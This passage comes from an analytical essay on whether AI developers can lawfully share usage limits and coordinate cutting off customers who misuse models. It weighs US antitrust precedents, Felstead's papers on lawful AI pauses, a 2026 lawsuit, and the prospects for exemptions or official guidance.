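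With a 0.9 probability of detection and a loss of $40 million, the misuser's expected loss is then $23 million, or $11.5 million with a substitute. Both still exceed the $10 million gain. In practice, the arbiter would rely heavily on the developer's evidence and share some of its mistakes, so honest customers would be less protected than these invented figures suggest.

This arrangement could suit a European ministry that worries about American sanctions. If Washington ordered the developer to withhold its key, the ministry and a European arbiter could still renew the licence. But US officials might see that as a way around such an order, and could forbid American developers to sell on those terms.

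### Common terms among developers

Every design so far works better if the customer can't move to a rival. Developers could try to prevent such moves by adopting the same usage limits and right to suspend. But a customer cut off by one developer could still sign the same terms with another and continue the misuse until the second developer noticed. To stop this, developers would have to warn each other about offenders or agree not to serve them, and both steps raise questions under competition law.

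Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits against its harms. They condemn a few kinds of agreement automatically, including price fixing and many agreements to limit output. Group boycotts, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone, can also be illegal. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, listed group boycotts when it argued that even Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cybersecurity partnership, risked breaking the act.

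The U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990) is a warning to suppliers that want to bargain jointly with a government. In 1983 about 100 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. Within ten days officials thought the criminal courts were close to collapse, and the city gave in. The court held that the boycott was illegal, despite the lawyers' arguments that better pay would mean better representation for their clients and that the boycott was a form of political expression.

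Developers could point out that the lawyers wanted more money, whereas a ban on mass surveillance would cost AI companies sales. This difference matters because the court had earlier protected a civil rights boycott whose participants sought no financial advantage. But developers that jointly refused the Pentagon's terms would still be competitors bargaining jointly with a buyer. In 1986 the court reviewed an agreement among Indiana dentists not to send X-rays to insurers, supposedly to protect patients. It examined the agreement's effects instead of condemning it automatically, and still found it unlawful.

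A safety argument may therefore not save an agreement. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a case in which the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a reason for engineers to ban competitive bidding. The paper is about an agreement to pause AI development, which is more drastic than common contract terms because it would keep products from everyone. But Felstead also points out that the commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that make an agreement effective help prove in court that competitors made one, and this applies to common terms too.

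The risk depends on how developers coordinate. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) compares four versions of a pause, and its reasoning suggests a similar ranking for contract terms.

| Form of coordination | Felstead's view for a pause | Likely equivalent for cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | Little concern | Each adopts similar terms by its own choice |
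| Contract among competitors | Considerable risk, possibly illegal automatically | Developers agree to refuse the same customer |
| Separate contracts with one auditor | Easier to defend, but still resembles a joint restriction | An auditor certifies offenders and each developer must suspend them |
| Legal requirement | No violation | A law requires every developer to enforce certain limits |

The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect rivals copying their models. The companies were unsure how much they could lawfully share. Warnings about customers that use models for crime might be easier to defend than a joint ban, provided each company examines the evidence and decides for itself. A false warning could still lock an innocent business out of several models at once.

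Legal uncertainty alone may deter developers from cooperating, because private plaintiffs can sue for triple damages. In September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. They relied largely on the chief executives' public statements, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies did not need to wait for one.

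An antitrust exemption looks unlikely soon. Senators had earlier sought a narrow one in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, doubted that the companies were sincere in asking for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). His suspicion is understandable, since large developers could use common safety terms to exclude smaller rivals that can't afford the monitoring.

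Official guidance has better prospects than an antitrust exemption. The FTC and the Justice Department have asked the public what new guidelines on cooperation between competitors should cover. Most of the experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance, including letters in which officials assess a specific plan beforehand. One suggested working through a standard-setting organisation. Such a body could publish a model suspension clause that each developer could use, change or ignore. EU guidelines on cooperation between competitors also favour standards that are voluntary and open to all.

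If the clause is voluntary, a developer could try to win customers by offering looser terms. A law requiring the clause would prevent this and largely remove the antitrust risk, though Felstead thought a comparable law on pauses was unlikely in the near term. A large buyer could get much the same result by putting one clause in all its suppliers' contracts. The Pentagon is already doing this with its any-lawful-use language, but that language weakens a developer's right to withdraw access.
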